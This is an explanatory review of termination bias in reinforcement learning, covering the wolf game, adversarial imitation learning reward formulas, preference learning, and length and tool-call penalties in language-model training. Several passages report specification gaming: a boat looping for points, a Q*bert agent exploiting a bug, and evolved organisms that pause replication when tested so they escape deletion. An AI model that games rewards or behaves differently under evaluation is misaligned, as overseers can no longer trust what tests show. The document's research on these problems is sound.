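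The best-known case of an agent that learned to end its own episodes comes from a small computer game that went viral on the Chinese web in 2021. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, summarizes an article about the game from the outlet AI Era. The game's designers trained wolves to catch sheep. A wolf received +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock and, to make it hurry, −0.1 for each second before a catch.

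After the first 20,000 rounds of training, the designers found that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. The wolves had learned to run into a rock, which ended their lives in the game. This lost them fewer points than chasing the sheep and failing to catch one.

The catch rate above which a wolf scores better by chasing sheep than by running into the rock depends on the length of a chase and the distance to the rock. ChinAI reports neither, so this calculation assumes chases of 20 seconds and a rock two seconds away. Running into the rock then scores −0.2 − 1 = −1.2. A chase loses 2 points for time and gains 10 points with probability p, so its expected return is 10p − 2. The two returns are equal at p = 0.08, so a wolf does better with the rock if it catches a sheep in fewer than 8% of its chases. If successful chases take only ten seconds, the threshold is about 7%.

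The break-even rate rises with the length of the chases. With chases of 12 seconds or less, the rock isn't the better choice even for a wolf that catches nothing. To break even, the wolf needs to succeed 18% of the time if chases last 30 seconds, and 48% of the time if they last a minute.

On the 20-second assumption, a competent wolf that succeeds half the time averages +3 per chase, so it does better to hunt. A beginner that succeeds 5% of the time averages −1.5, which is only 0.3 points worse than the rock, but that is enough for training to favour the rock. The wolf then chases less, so it gets less practice. If it still chases in one episode out of fifty, and each round of training is one episode, then 20,000 rounds contain 400 chases and only about 20 catches to learn from. A wolf in this position would get worse at catching sheep as training went on, as the designers observed.

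Some people who read about the game blamed the rewards, but one of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said in a Bilibili video that the main problem was too little training. After the designers added more training rounds, the wolves improved and eventually learned to catch sheep.

The wolves' improvement with further training suggests that hunting scored better all along and that they had been caught in a local optimum. If hitting the rock had been the best choice however well they learned to hunt, more training should have made them hit it more consistently. ChinAI mentions no other change to the game, but it also describes no comparison between different reward settings, so how much the rewards contributed is unknown.

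The critics still had a point. On the assumed figures, a penalty of 2 for the rock instead of 1 would have made hunting the better choice even for a wolf that never caught anything, so beginners would have had no incentive to give up. The rock was attractive because the rewards favored it for bad hunters and the wolves had trained too briefly to become good ones. Raising the penalty or training longer could have helped, and the designers chose longer training, which left the rewards unchanged.

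Many people on Weibo, a social media platform, recognized their own burnout in the wolf. One wrote that the experiment explained "why so many young people are no longer willing to work hard anymore". In another user's comparison, the wolves were temporary workers, the seconds they lost were their youth, and the sheep were promotions, bonuses and a good marriage that they would never get. Running into the rock was *tangping*, or "lying flat", a popular term for refusing to compete or work overtime.

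The comparison matches the arithmetic fairly well, since giving up is the better choice when success is unlikely and every moment of trying brings a penalty. It fits the outcome less well, because the wolf's chance of success was low for lack of practice and rose with training, whereas the writer complained that nobody would get the promotions however hard they worked. The story also led to discussion of AI safety, including a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that collected 28 examples of AI systems behaving unpredictably.

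The wolf game demonstrates the behaviour, but it was not a controlled experiment. Its designers described the rewards, saw the behaviour appear and later removed it. A controlled experiment would involve training otherwise identical wolves under different rewards and comparing how often they hit the rock.

### A room, a race and some planned deaths

Irpan reports a case that is closer to the corridor. A coworker was training an agent to navigate a room. An episode ended if the agent walked out of bounds, and the coworker set no penalty for leaving. Negative rewards were plentiful in the room and positive ones were hard to get. The agent learned to leave quickly, because leaving gave zero reward and staying would probably bring more negative rewards.

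Irpan describes this story and several others like it as secondhand anecdotes. He says he hasn't seen videos of the behaviour, but his own experience with reinforcement learning makes the stories plausible to him. He gives no figures for the rewards, so we can't tell from his account whether leaving was the best available policy or only a local optimum. The remark that positive reward was "too hard to achieve" is consistent with both, because the room may have been too difficult for any agent of that kind, or this one may have stopped before it became any good at it.

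Better-documented cases often involve the opposite tendency. Irpan also discusses a boat-racing game that OpenAI had described in a blog post and shown on video. The boat was supposed to finish the race, but it earned points for passing checkpoints and collecting power-ups. Circling to collect power-ups earned more than finishing, so the trained boat never finished. This is also a demonstration, and it shows survival bias, in which positive rewards for continuing lead an agent to avoid reaching the goal, just as negative rewards might lead an agent to rush towards failure.

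An agent can also die deliberately in a game without trying to end it. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games but sometimes that's by cheating* relays a New Scientist report on a program that learned the arcade game Q*bert through an evolutionary method. The program found a software bug that gave it points, and it also found a way to progress through the game by carefully planning its deaths. A Q*bert player has several lives, so losing one doesn't end the game. A video of the death alone wouldn't distinguish this behaviour from early termination, because the two differ only in whether rewards follow the death.

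ChinAI retells an older story in which inactivity had a similar purpose. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying the evolution of simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they could replicate. After each mutation, his system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to pause replication in the test environment, which kept them from being deleted, and to resume it once they were back in the population. An observer who saw only the test would have concluded that they had stopped replicating. Ofria then randomized the inputs in the test so that the organisms couldn't easily detect it. They evolved to speed up their replication only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

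Controlled experiments with hand-written rewards provide evidence for parts of the mechanism. In an experiment by Pardo and colleagues, a hopper learned to fall just before its time ran out, which shows that agents can learn to time a fall. But the hopper had no step penalties to escape, so the experiment doesn't show that negative rewards lead agents to fall early.

To test whether negative rewards make an agent stop early, an experimenter has to change the sign of the rewards and keep everything else the same. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) did this with rewards that a program had learned from demonstrations. In a grid task called GoToDoor, negative rewards led to shorter episodes and fewer successes than rewards with no bias toward either sign.

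## What happens when the reward is learned from demonstrations or human judgements?

The GoToDoor experiment used learned rewards instead of handwritten ones. A program estimated how closely each of the agent's steps resembled an expert's, and a formula turned the estimate into a reward. Some common formulas can only give positive rewards, and others can only give negative ones. So before the program has seen any demonstrations, a programmer who picks one of these formulas has already built in a bias for or against ending the episode.

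### From a probability to a reward

Designers use adversarial imitation learning when they can show a task done well but can't easily write a reward for it. They start with demonstrations, which are lists of the states an expert was in and the actions the expert took there. The agent attempts the task, and its states and actions are recorded in the same way. A second program, the discriminator, receives steps from both lists and learns to estimate the probability D that a given step came from the expert. A formula converts D into a reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to earn more of it. The cycle then repeats with new attempts by the agent. If the agent comes to match the expert exactly, the discriminator can't distinguish their steps, and D is 0.5 at every step.

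The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. Programmers have used three formulas with it and its relatives. With natural logarithms they give these rewards:

| Formula | D = 0.2 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −1.39 | 0 | 2.20 |

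All three give a higher reward for a step that looks more like the expert's. But D lies between 0 and 1, so log D is always negative and −log(1 − D) is always positive, whatever the demonstrations contain. Only the combined formula in the bottom row can take either sign. (Some papers define D as the probability that the step came from the agent, which swaps D and 1 − D throughout.)

Suppose the corridor robot learns from an expert who walks straight to the goal, with log D as the reward and γ = 0.9. A robot that copies the expert perfectly has D = 0.5, so it receives −0.69 on each of ten steps, for a return of −4.51. A robot that walks off the edge, with D = 0.2 on both steps, scores −3.06, which is better than perfect imitation. Because log D has no lower limit, falling scores worse than the expert's walk if the discriminator becomes certain enough to give both steps a D below about 0.09.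 A well-trained discriminator may well do so, since no demonstration goes near the drop. But a robot that has just started learning still has reason to fall, because its clumsy attempts at walking also bring a D far below 0.5.

### Learning what an ending is worth

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed how the always-positive formula can make an agent delay finishing. In its example, the expert moves from one state to a second and then to the goal. An agent could instead step back once from the second state to the first before finishing. The step back earns almost nothing, because the expert never takes it, but it lets the agent repeat the expert's first step and collect the reward for it again.

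The best possible discriminator's output D for each step depends on how often the expert and this agent take it. The step from the first state to the second makes up half of the steps of both, so it gets D = 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so it gets D = 2/3. With γ = 0.99, the detour has a return of 2.44 and the expert's route has a return of 1.78, so the agent gets a higher return by not imitating the expert.

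According to Kostrikov and colleagues, log D has the reverse problem and fails in tasks where the agent should survive for a long time. They also criticise the combined formula, even though it can take either sign. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent's steps from the expert's, so D is low and most rewards are negative. They report that agents at this stage commonly learn to finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert. In the corridor, a D of 0.2 everywhere would give a reward of −1.39 at each step, which acts as a step penalty.

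In each case the agent compares learned rewards with the value of ending the episode, which is fixed at zero rather than learned. Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for the absorbing state as well. Their program adds absorbing-state steps to the end of each finished run by the expert or the agent. An extra input is set to 1 for these steps, and all the other inputs are zero. The discriminator then estimates D for the absorbing state as it does for any other, and the agent keeps receiving the resulting reward after the episode has ended.

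If D is 0.5 in the corridor's absorbing state, the log D formula gives −0.69 at every step after the ending as well as before it. The return is then −6.93 for perfect imitation and −8.67 for the fall, so falling no longer scores better. The real gap would probably be larger, because absorbing steps make up a bigger share of a short run than of the expert's long one, so the discriminator would tend to classify them as the agent's and give them a D below 0.5.

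Kostrikov and colleagues tested the remedy on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People recorded 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset and controller. The agent failed completely to imitate the demonstrations when it used the always-positive formula with no reward for the absorbing state, but it learned quickly with the learned absorbing-state reward. The new program also needed about a tenth as much practice as earlier ones on average, because of a separate change that let it reuse old experience.

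### Four doors, one of them red

The robot-arm tests did not include a task with both a goal ending and a failure ending, which is the kind of task where termination bias causes harm. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara filled this gap in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They call a reward formula neutral if it can be positive or negative, and they tested log D − log(1 − D) against the alternatives in five small grid worlds.

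Two of the worlds end only when the agent succeeds, apart from a time limit. In Empty it walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and unlock a door. The other three can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift the agent crosses a room with lava near the walls, and touching the lava ends the episode. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded:

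| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| +0.69 at every step | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −0.69 at every step | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

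In GoToDoor, the log D agents had shorter episodes and a slightly lower success rate, as termination bias would predict, but the evidence is weak. Each figure in the table comes from three trained agents with 20 recorded runs each, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.97 is only two or three runs. The gaps in RedBlueDoors and DistShift are larger and in the same direction. The two formulas also differ in more than their sign, since the neutral one adds a large bonus for steps that the discriminator confidently attributes to the expert.

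The bottom two rows are a cleaner test. Here the experimenters fixed D at 0.5, so that the agent learned nothing from the demonstrations and the two rewards differed only in sign. With +0.69 per step the agents never succeeded at anything. With −0.69 they solved Empty every time, because the goal was the only way to end the episode early. In RedBlueDoors they never succeeded, presumably because they went straight to the blue door. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues explain, the agents opened the nearest door, which should be the red one a quarter of the time. (They give a success rate of 0.25 in their text and 0.38 in their table.)

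The learned absorbing-state reward did worst where an agent could end the episode in several ways. It scored 0.26 in GoToDoor, about what an agent would score by opening doors at random. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the single absorbing state, which looks the same whichever door the agent has opened. If much of the return comes from being in that state, the agent has little incentive to pick the right door. However, they tested their own variant of Kostrikov and colleagues' program, one that cannot reuse old experience, and it learned slowly even in the simpler worlds. They also did not try marking each kind of ending differently.

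The remedy also has practical drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that it makes a finite task endless and requires extra code around the environment. Jena and colleagues add that some environments can't be modified this way.

Their own argument for the neutral formula assumes a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward R for each expert action and −R for any other. An agent that loops then receives −R for every step back, and an agent that quits early receives −R for its last action where the expert receives R, so neither can score higher than the expert. With a reward of R for expert actions and 0 for others, looping can score at least as well as finishing whenever γ is 0.618 or higher, which includes nearly all values used in practice. But an agent early in training with a real discriminator may earn negative rewards almost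 everywhere, as Kostrikov and colleagues observed. The neutral formula worked best in these grid worlds, but the expert needed only about ten steps there, so the result is weak evidence about a walking robot that must stay upright for a thousand.

### When a bias looks like skill

The agents with −0.69 per step reached the goal in Empty every time with no usable information from the demonstrations, so reaching it doesn't show that an agent learned from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues found the same effect in Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. They fixed D at 0.5 and used the always-positive formula, so the robot received 0.69 for every step it stayed up. It reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions directly.

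A researcher who compared the two methods on Hopper alone might conclude that the adversarial one had learned more from the demonstrations. The developers of imitation, an open-source library of imitation and reward-learning algorithms, warn about such comparisons in its documentation. They point out that an algorithm can solve MountainCar, or the pole-balancing task CartPole, by learning only the sign of the reward, a single bit. An algorithm whose formula already has the right sign doesn't need to learn that bit.

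Freire and colleagues designed their pair of three-state tasks, called EarlyTerm, to expose this, since a biased algorithm should do well on one and badly on the other. They trained each algorithm 15 times on each task and scored it on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 1. Three implementations of GAIL gave opposite results:

| Implementation of GAIL | Every reward +1 | Every reward −1 |
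|---|---|---|
| imitation library | Expert level | Worse than random |
| Stable Baselines library | Expert level | Worse than random |
| Code published by Justin Fu | Worse than random | Expert level |

All three are versions of the same algorithm, trained on demonstrations from an optimal expert. Freire and colleagues conclude that two of the implementations have a positive bias and Fu's has a negative one. Fu's code would look worse than the others on a benchmark of only survival tasks and better on a benchmark of races to a goal. The wrong bias can also lower a score by much more than the right one raises it. When every reward was −1, poor policies could score below −3 on the scale, and Freire and colleagues cut off the scores at −1 to keep them comparable with other tasks.

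### What comparisons leave open

Instead of demonstrating a task, people can watch two attempts and choose the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games in this way. Contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and a neural network learned to predict their choices by assigning a reward to every step. In the basic model, the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

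P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(S_B − S_A))

where S_A and S_B are the sums of the predicted rewards in each clip. If S_A is 2 and S_B is 1, the probability is 73%. Now suppose that both clips have 25 steps and that the network adds 1 to every reward. The sums become 27 and 26, and the probability is still 73%. Equal-length clips therefore can't determine the constant part of the reward, however many of them people compare. Yet that constant can determine whether an agent does better to end an episode or prolong it.

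The EarlyTerm tasks are the extreme case, because all clips of the same length have the same total reward. When Freire and colleagues tested an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method on these tasks, the reward network learned nothing from the comparisons and kept its random starting values throughout training. Some of the resulting agents matched the expert, and others did no better than random.

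Christiano and colleagues knew that the comparisons left the position of the rewards "underdetermined", so they shifted the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero. In a task where episodes can end, this would make ending an episode worth as much as continuing with average rewards, so an agent that expected below-average rewards would gain by ending it.

Christiano and colleagues removed or hid the endings that their agents could have exploited. The robots' episodes no longer stopped after a fall. Instead, there was a penalty for leaving the normal range of positions, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the learning algorithm wasn't told, so play looked like one continuous episode. The researchers instructed contractors to treat a clip in which the player might be dying as "definitely bad" and the time just after a death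 as average play. They said they made these changes because they wanted the agent to learn only from people, and a rule that stops the episode when a robot falls already contains information about the task. They didn't give as a reason that comparisons leave the reward's constant undetermined.

Knox and colleagues tried to recover the constant without removing the endings. They fixed the reward in the absorbing state at zero and included clips in which the episode ends partway through. Suppose the episode ends after the first step of one three-step clip but continues through all three steps of another. Adding the constant b to every reward outside the absorbing state raises the first clip's total by b and the second's by 3b. The constant therefore affects which clip people are predicted to prefer, so their answers provide evidence about it.

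They tested this with human judgements of their delivery game. When they removed the pairs containing clips that ended early, the agent trained with the standard model scored −12.7, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. They argue that the missing constant is enough to explain this failure. An agent trained on the same reduced data scored 0.999 with an alternative model, which assumes that people judge how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. Adding a constant to the reward can change which actions are best, so under this model people's choices contain information about the constant even when no clip ends early.

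This is strong evidence for one small game, but Knox and colleagues call their fix imperfect. Setting the absorbing state to zero assumes that people attach no value to the time after an episode ends. A person might think that an agent that finishes early can do something else useful, and so judge a short clip more favourably than the model predicts.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The experiments on adversarial formulas date from 2018 to 2020, and the algorithms have since changed, but the warning about endings still applies. The developers of the imitation library advise researchers to evaluate reward-learning algorithms only on fixed-length episodes. *imitation* (2022), the paper that introduced the library, already pointed users to this advice. The software now stops with an error if someone tries to use variable-length episodes for preference learning, GAIL or a related adversarial method.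 Users can override the check for purposes such as studying the bias or training a robot on a task as hard as a Rubik's cube, where ending the episode when the robot falls over reveals little about the solution. In the developers' view, a learned absorbing-state reward doesn't make variable-length episodes safe for benchmarks, because it lets every algorithm exploit the information in the endings equally well.

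Some recent work keeps episode endings and chooses the sign of the reward to suit them. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, used rewards learned from demonstrations to improve a large pretrained model that controls a robot arm. Their formula gives positive rewards for the expert's actions, which would encourage the arm to prolong its episodes, so they shift the rewards to make them all negative. Only success leads to the absorbing state, so the arm can't escape the penalties by failing. In simulation, the method succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of six tasks.

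Other designers still end episodes on failure to save training time. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) trains simulated animals, including a rat and a fruit fly, to reproduce recorded movements, and ends an episode when the body strays too far from the recording. If rewards were negative, this rule would let an agent that imitates poorly avoid further penalties by straying far enough to end the episode.

Runs that end in failure can also distort training when there are no demonstrations and the agent learns which actions tend to lead to which future states. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) found that a method of this kind systematically overestimates the value of actions that risk failure, because it learns from the future states it observes and a run that ends in a crash has fewer of them. If two routes lead to the goal equally often among surviving runs, but half the runs on one route crash, a method that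 compares only the observed future states will rate the routes too similarly. Two corrections that account for the missing future states, one for the value estimates and one for the policy, improved survival and success in navigation and walking tasks.

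## Do penalties on length and effort make language models stop early?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Every token takes computing time, so developers who train models to reason through problems often penalize length. This is a step penalty, and it can affect a model much as it affects the corridor robot. In one experiment, it shortened a small model's answers by 90% and lowered its accuracy on a set of math problems from 88.8% to 68.0%. But other length penalties have reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all, and a penalty for wrong answers can make a model write more.

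### Responses as episodes

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each response as an episode. The state is the question plus the text so far, and each new token is an action. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches its token limit, so a language model, unlike the corridor robot, can end its episode at any step.

A model can also work as an agent, calling tools such as a search engine over several turns. It usually ends the run by submitting a final answer, but refusing or admitting failure ends the run too. Developers may subtract from the reward for each call or turn. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, admitting failure earns the same as a wrong answer of equal length.

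In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) note that this kind of training commonly uses a discount factor of 1, so the undiscounted stopping inequality applies.

### The break-even chance of success

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared eleven reward formulas on the same small model. One of them charges every answer for its length:

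r = c − 0.3 × ℓ/8,192

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, and 8,192 is the most tokens the model may write. The model also earns 1 point for using the required answer format, but this point cancels out when both answers being compared use it.

Suppose that a serious attempt at a problem takes 6,000 tokens and a hasty answer, certain to be wrong, takes 500. The hasty answer scores −0.02. The serious attempt incurs a length penalty of 0.22 and receives a reward of 1 with probability p, so its expected score is p − 0.22. The expected scores are equal when p = 0.3 × 5,500/8,192, or about 0.20. Below that probability, the model scores higher on average by giving the hasty answer. For example, a serious attempt averages −0.12 if the model has a 10% chance of solving the problem, and 0.28 if it has a 50% chance.

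The token limit can raise the break-even chance, because a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer also loses the format point. A 10% risk of this would raise the break-even chance from 20% to about 30%. Without that risk, the break-even chance can't exceed 30%, because the length penalty is at most 0.3. The incentive to give up therefore applies only to problems the model usually gets wrong.

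### Accuracy and length together

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 15,000 math problems. In one run they used the reward above, and in another they rewarded right answers with no charge for length. They kept everything else the same, so the comparison isolates the penalty. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per response on three sets of test problems:

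| Test problems | Before training | No length charge | Length charge, step 400 | Length charge, step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 4,091 | 86.8%, 3,279 | 68.0%, 561 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3%, 9,579 | 56.2%, 7,982 | 54.2%, 7,150 | 32.5%, 1,222 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0%, 13,298 | 33.3%, 11,836 | 30.0%, 11,643 | 0.0%, 1,810 |

At step 400 the charge looked like a success, with shorter answers and almost the same accuracy. By step 1,200 the model had stopped solving any of the 30 problems from AIME, a difficult American math contest. (The figures without a charge come from step 1,000.)

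The reward favored this collapse on some problems but not others. Applied to the averages in the table, the formula gives a MATH-500 score of 0.68 before training, 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at step 1,200, so training continued past a better policy. On AIME the score rose from −0.19 to −0.13 and then to −0.07, so the model's return improved during the collapse. On OlympiadBench the score was 0.28 at both step 400 and step 1,200. These figures are rough because the tests allowed responses twice as long as training did.

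*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a run in which the reward clearly favored shorter, worse answers. A one-billion-parameter Llama model earned 1 for a right answer and lost 0.005 for every token, so ten more tokens were worth writing only if they raised the chance of success by at least five percentage points. After 50 training steps, its answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4. Its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%, but its average score had risen from 0.15 to 0.21. On a harder version of the same problems, the untrained model would have averaged −0.33, worse than the score of about 0 for stopping immediately. Because the comparison is with the model before training, it isolates the effect of the penalty less cleanly than the comparison by Lee and colleagues.

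### Why the pressure doesn't fade

The MATH-500 result needs another explanation, since the model ended with a lower score than it had at step 400. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so it favors answers with above-average rewards. It samples a group of answers to each problem, here 16. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.

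Suppose a group has two answers, both wrong, with lengths of 3,000 and 3,100 tokens. Their rewards are −0.110 and −0.114, but after the division their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for a right answer paired with a wrong one. A length penalty thirty times smaller would give the same advantages, because the size of the penalty cancels out.

Groups with no right answer are most common on hard problems. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a model solves a problem 20% of the time, 2.8% of its groups of 16 answers contain no right answer. At a success rate of 5%, the figure is 44%. In all such groups, the model learns only to be brief.

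The division keeps the pressure at full strength even as the differences in length within a group become very small. Lee and colleagues go further and say that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths converge, but the division prevents any advantage in a group of 16 from exceeding about 4.

They also trained the model with three smaller weights on the length of wrong answers, down to 0.01, and accuracy collapsed each time. They conclude that any continuous length penalty on wrong answers is dangerous. These runs are weaker evidence than the runs with a uniform penalty, because the formula printed for them penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. This is the opposite of the proposed mechanism, so either the formula is misprinted or something else caused the collapse.

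### Charging only for right answers

Many designers avoid creating an incentive to give up by penalizing length only when the answer is right. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length and a right one earns 1 + 0.3 × (1 − ℓ/8,192), where ℓ is the response's length. A response that is sure to fail therefore never scores better than one that might succeed.

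The reward can still favor a hasty attempt over a careful one. A right answer earns 1.08 after 6,000 tokens and 1.28 after 500, so the hasty attempt earns more on average if its success rate is more than 84% of the careful attempt's. For example, if the careful attempt solves a problem half the time, a hasty attempt that solves it 43% of the time earns more on average.

Lee and colleagues trained the model with this reward twice, from different random starting points. One run kept 84.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 2,255 tokens per response, while the other collapsed to 59.6% with 591 tokens. Even the better run fell from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME. Two runs are too few to establish how often the design fails, but they show that exempting wrong answers from the penalty is not enough to prevent a collapse.

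Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyze a similar reward, which falls linearly with the length of a correct answer. They argue that a fixed penalty is too strong for hard problems, which need long reasoning, and too weak for easy ones. Their measurements only partly fit this argument. When they trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a linear length penalty, its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2% on the easy GSM8K problems but only from 31.1% to 27.5% on the harder AIME problems. GSM8K answers shrank by 87% and AIME answers by 22%, so accuracy fell more where the model shortened its answers more. Their own design compares the lengths of correct answers only with one another and weakens the penalty on problems the model often gets wrong. It kept GSM8K accuracy at 86.9% with 672 tokens instead of 1,700.

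Another design, called ALP, makes the length penalty proportional to the model's success rate on the problem. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) gives its formula. If the success rate is p and the base penalty per token is β, a long attempt of n tokens has an expected score of p − βpn, while a wrong answer of s tokens scores −βps. Both scores are proportional to p, so the long attempt is better whenever β(n − s) is less than 1, however hard the problem is. But the penalty stops shrinking once the success rate falls below one correct answer per group, and below that level giving up can again score higher.

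*Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the most cautious approach and trains for brevity only on problems where every sampled answer is right.

Some length penalties have done no measurable harm, and a moderate one can improve accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained models with several kinds and strengths of penalty, and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate response length. Their Qwen3-4B-Base model solved 24.7% of the AIME 2024 problems when trained with the ALP penalty, using about 6,600 tokens per response. Without a penalty, it used more than 12,000 tokens and solved 19.5%. Longer reasoning made the model's most frequent answer right more often, but its individual answers also varied more. A smaller model did at least as well without a penalty, so a penalty doesn't always help.

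The training method also matters. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes lost accuracy to poor optimization rather than crude penalties. It combines a simple cutoff for long responses with several changes to the training algorithm, and reports answers more than 70% shorter with better accuracy than earlier methods. Lee and colleagues kept the algorithm and changed the reward. They gave a brevity bonus only for correct answers, measured it against the model's recent response lengths, and reduced it when accuracy dropped. The one small model they tested scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, close to its original accuracy, with responses 62% shorter.

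### Charges for tools and turns

An agent penalized for each tool call has an incentive to answer before looking anything up. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a uniform penalty may discourage an agent from using tools on the hard questions that need them. Their main comparisons don't measure this effect because they omit OTC, the uniform penalty the paper criticizes.

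An agent can learn to make fewer tool calls without losing accuracy. One training method samples 16 runs per question, at least two of them without tools, and reduces the reward for extra calls mainly when the question is easy. If only one of the 16 runs succeeds, it keeps at least 94% of its reward however many calls it makes. Across four sets of questions that require searching, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 2.08 calls and a score of 51.6, compared with 2.87 calls and 46.8 after ordinary GRPO training. The method also changes how much the model learns from individual tokens, so the gain may not come from the penalty.

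*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tests a simpler rule. The reward is −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right answer, minus 0.05 for each tool call. The model has at most 16 turns, so a right answer always earns at least 0.2, more than a wrong one. A seven-billion-parameter model's average number of tool calls fell from 6.83 to 2.77, with no reported loss of accuracy.

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) penalizes turns instead of calls. Its agent has up to five turns, and credit for a correct answer shrinks as it uses them. The credit never falls below a set minimum, so the agent still has a reason to answer correctly on the last turn.

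These experiments report average calls and accuracy, which can't show whether an agent abandoned tasks it could have finished. They therefore don't establish that penalizing tool use or turns makes agents give up. To test this, an experimenter would have to train the same agent with and without the penalty and count how often it quits tasks it has solved before.

Developers can also penalize visible signs of reflection. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for correct answers that shrinks each time the model writes a word such as "wait" or "hmm". Near the end of training, the model used 0.6 of these words per math response, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. It isn't clear from the count alone whether the model reconsidered its work less often or only stopped using those words.

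### When a penalty makes answers longer

A penalty for a wrong answer, applied once at the end, can instead make a model stop later. Discounting gives an agent a reason to delay such a penalty. Language models usually train without discounting, but the training algorithm can still push them towards longer wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues trace this to how GRPO divides an answer's contribution to training by its number of tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training discourages each token of a long wrong answer less. For right answers, the same division favors short ones.

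Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on math problems with ordinary GRPO kept writing longer responses even after its reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Because it removes both divisions together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from removing the length division.

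The effect was small in *R²PO* (2026), which measured the length of answers to 100 grade-school problems. After GRPO training, wrong answers averaged 295 tokens, up from 281, while right answers still averaged 212.

Fatemi and colleagues find a similar effect in an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO commonly reduces the final reward's influence on a token by 5% for each token that separates them. Summed over all the tokens in a long response, this influence comes to about 20 times the final reward, regardless of the exact length. A final reward of −0.5 therefore gives a total of about −10, which averages −0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens and −0.001 over 10,000. The longer response earns no more reward, but its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is smaller. This calculation leaves out the algorithm's running estimates of value.

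To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it could never solve, so its reward stayed at −0.5. As the responses grew longer, the training loss fell. This fits the explanation, but the test had no matching PPO run with a different final reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's negative sign.

Both groups predict that GRPO makes wrong answers longer, but they disagree about why. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer adds more terms to the loss as well as dividing it by a larger number. In their account, a negative advantage makes every token of a wrong answer less likely, including the one that ended it, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than one trained on right answers alone.

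### Short answers with other causes

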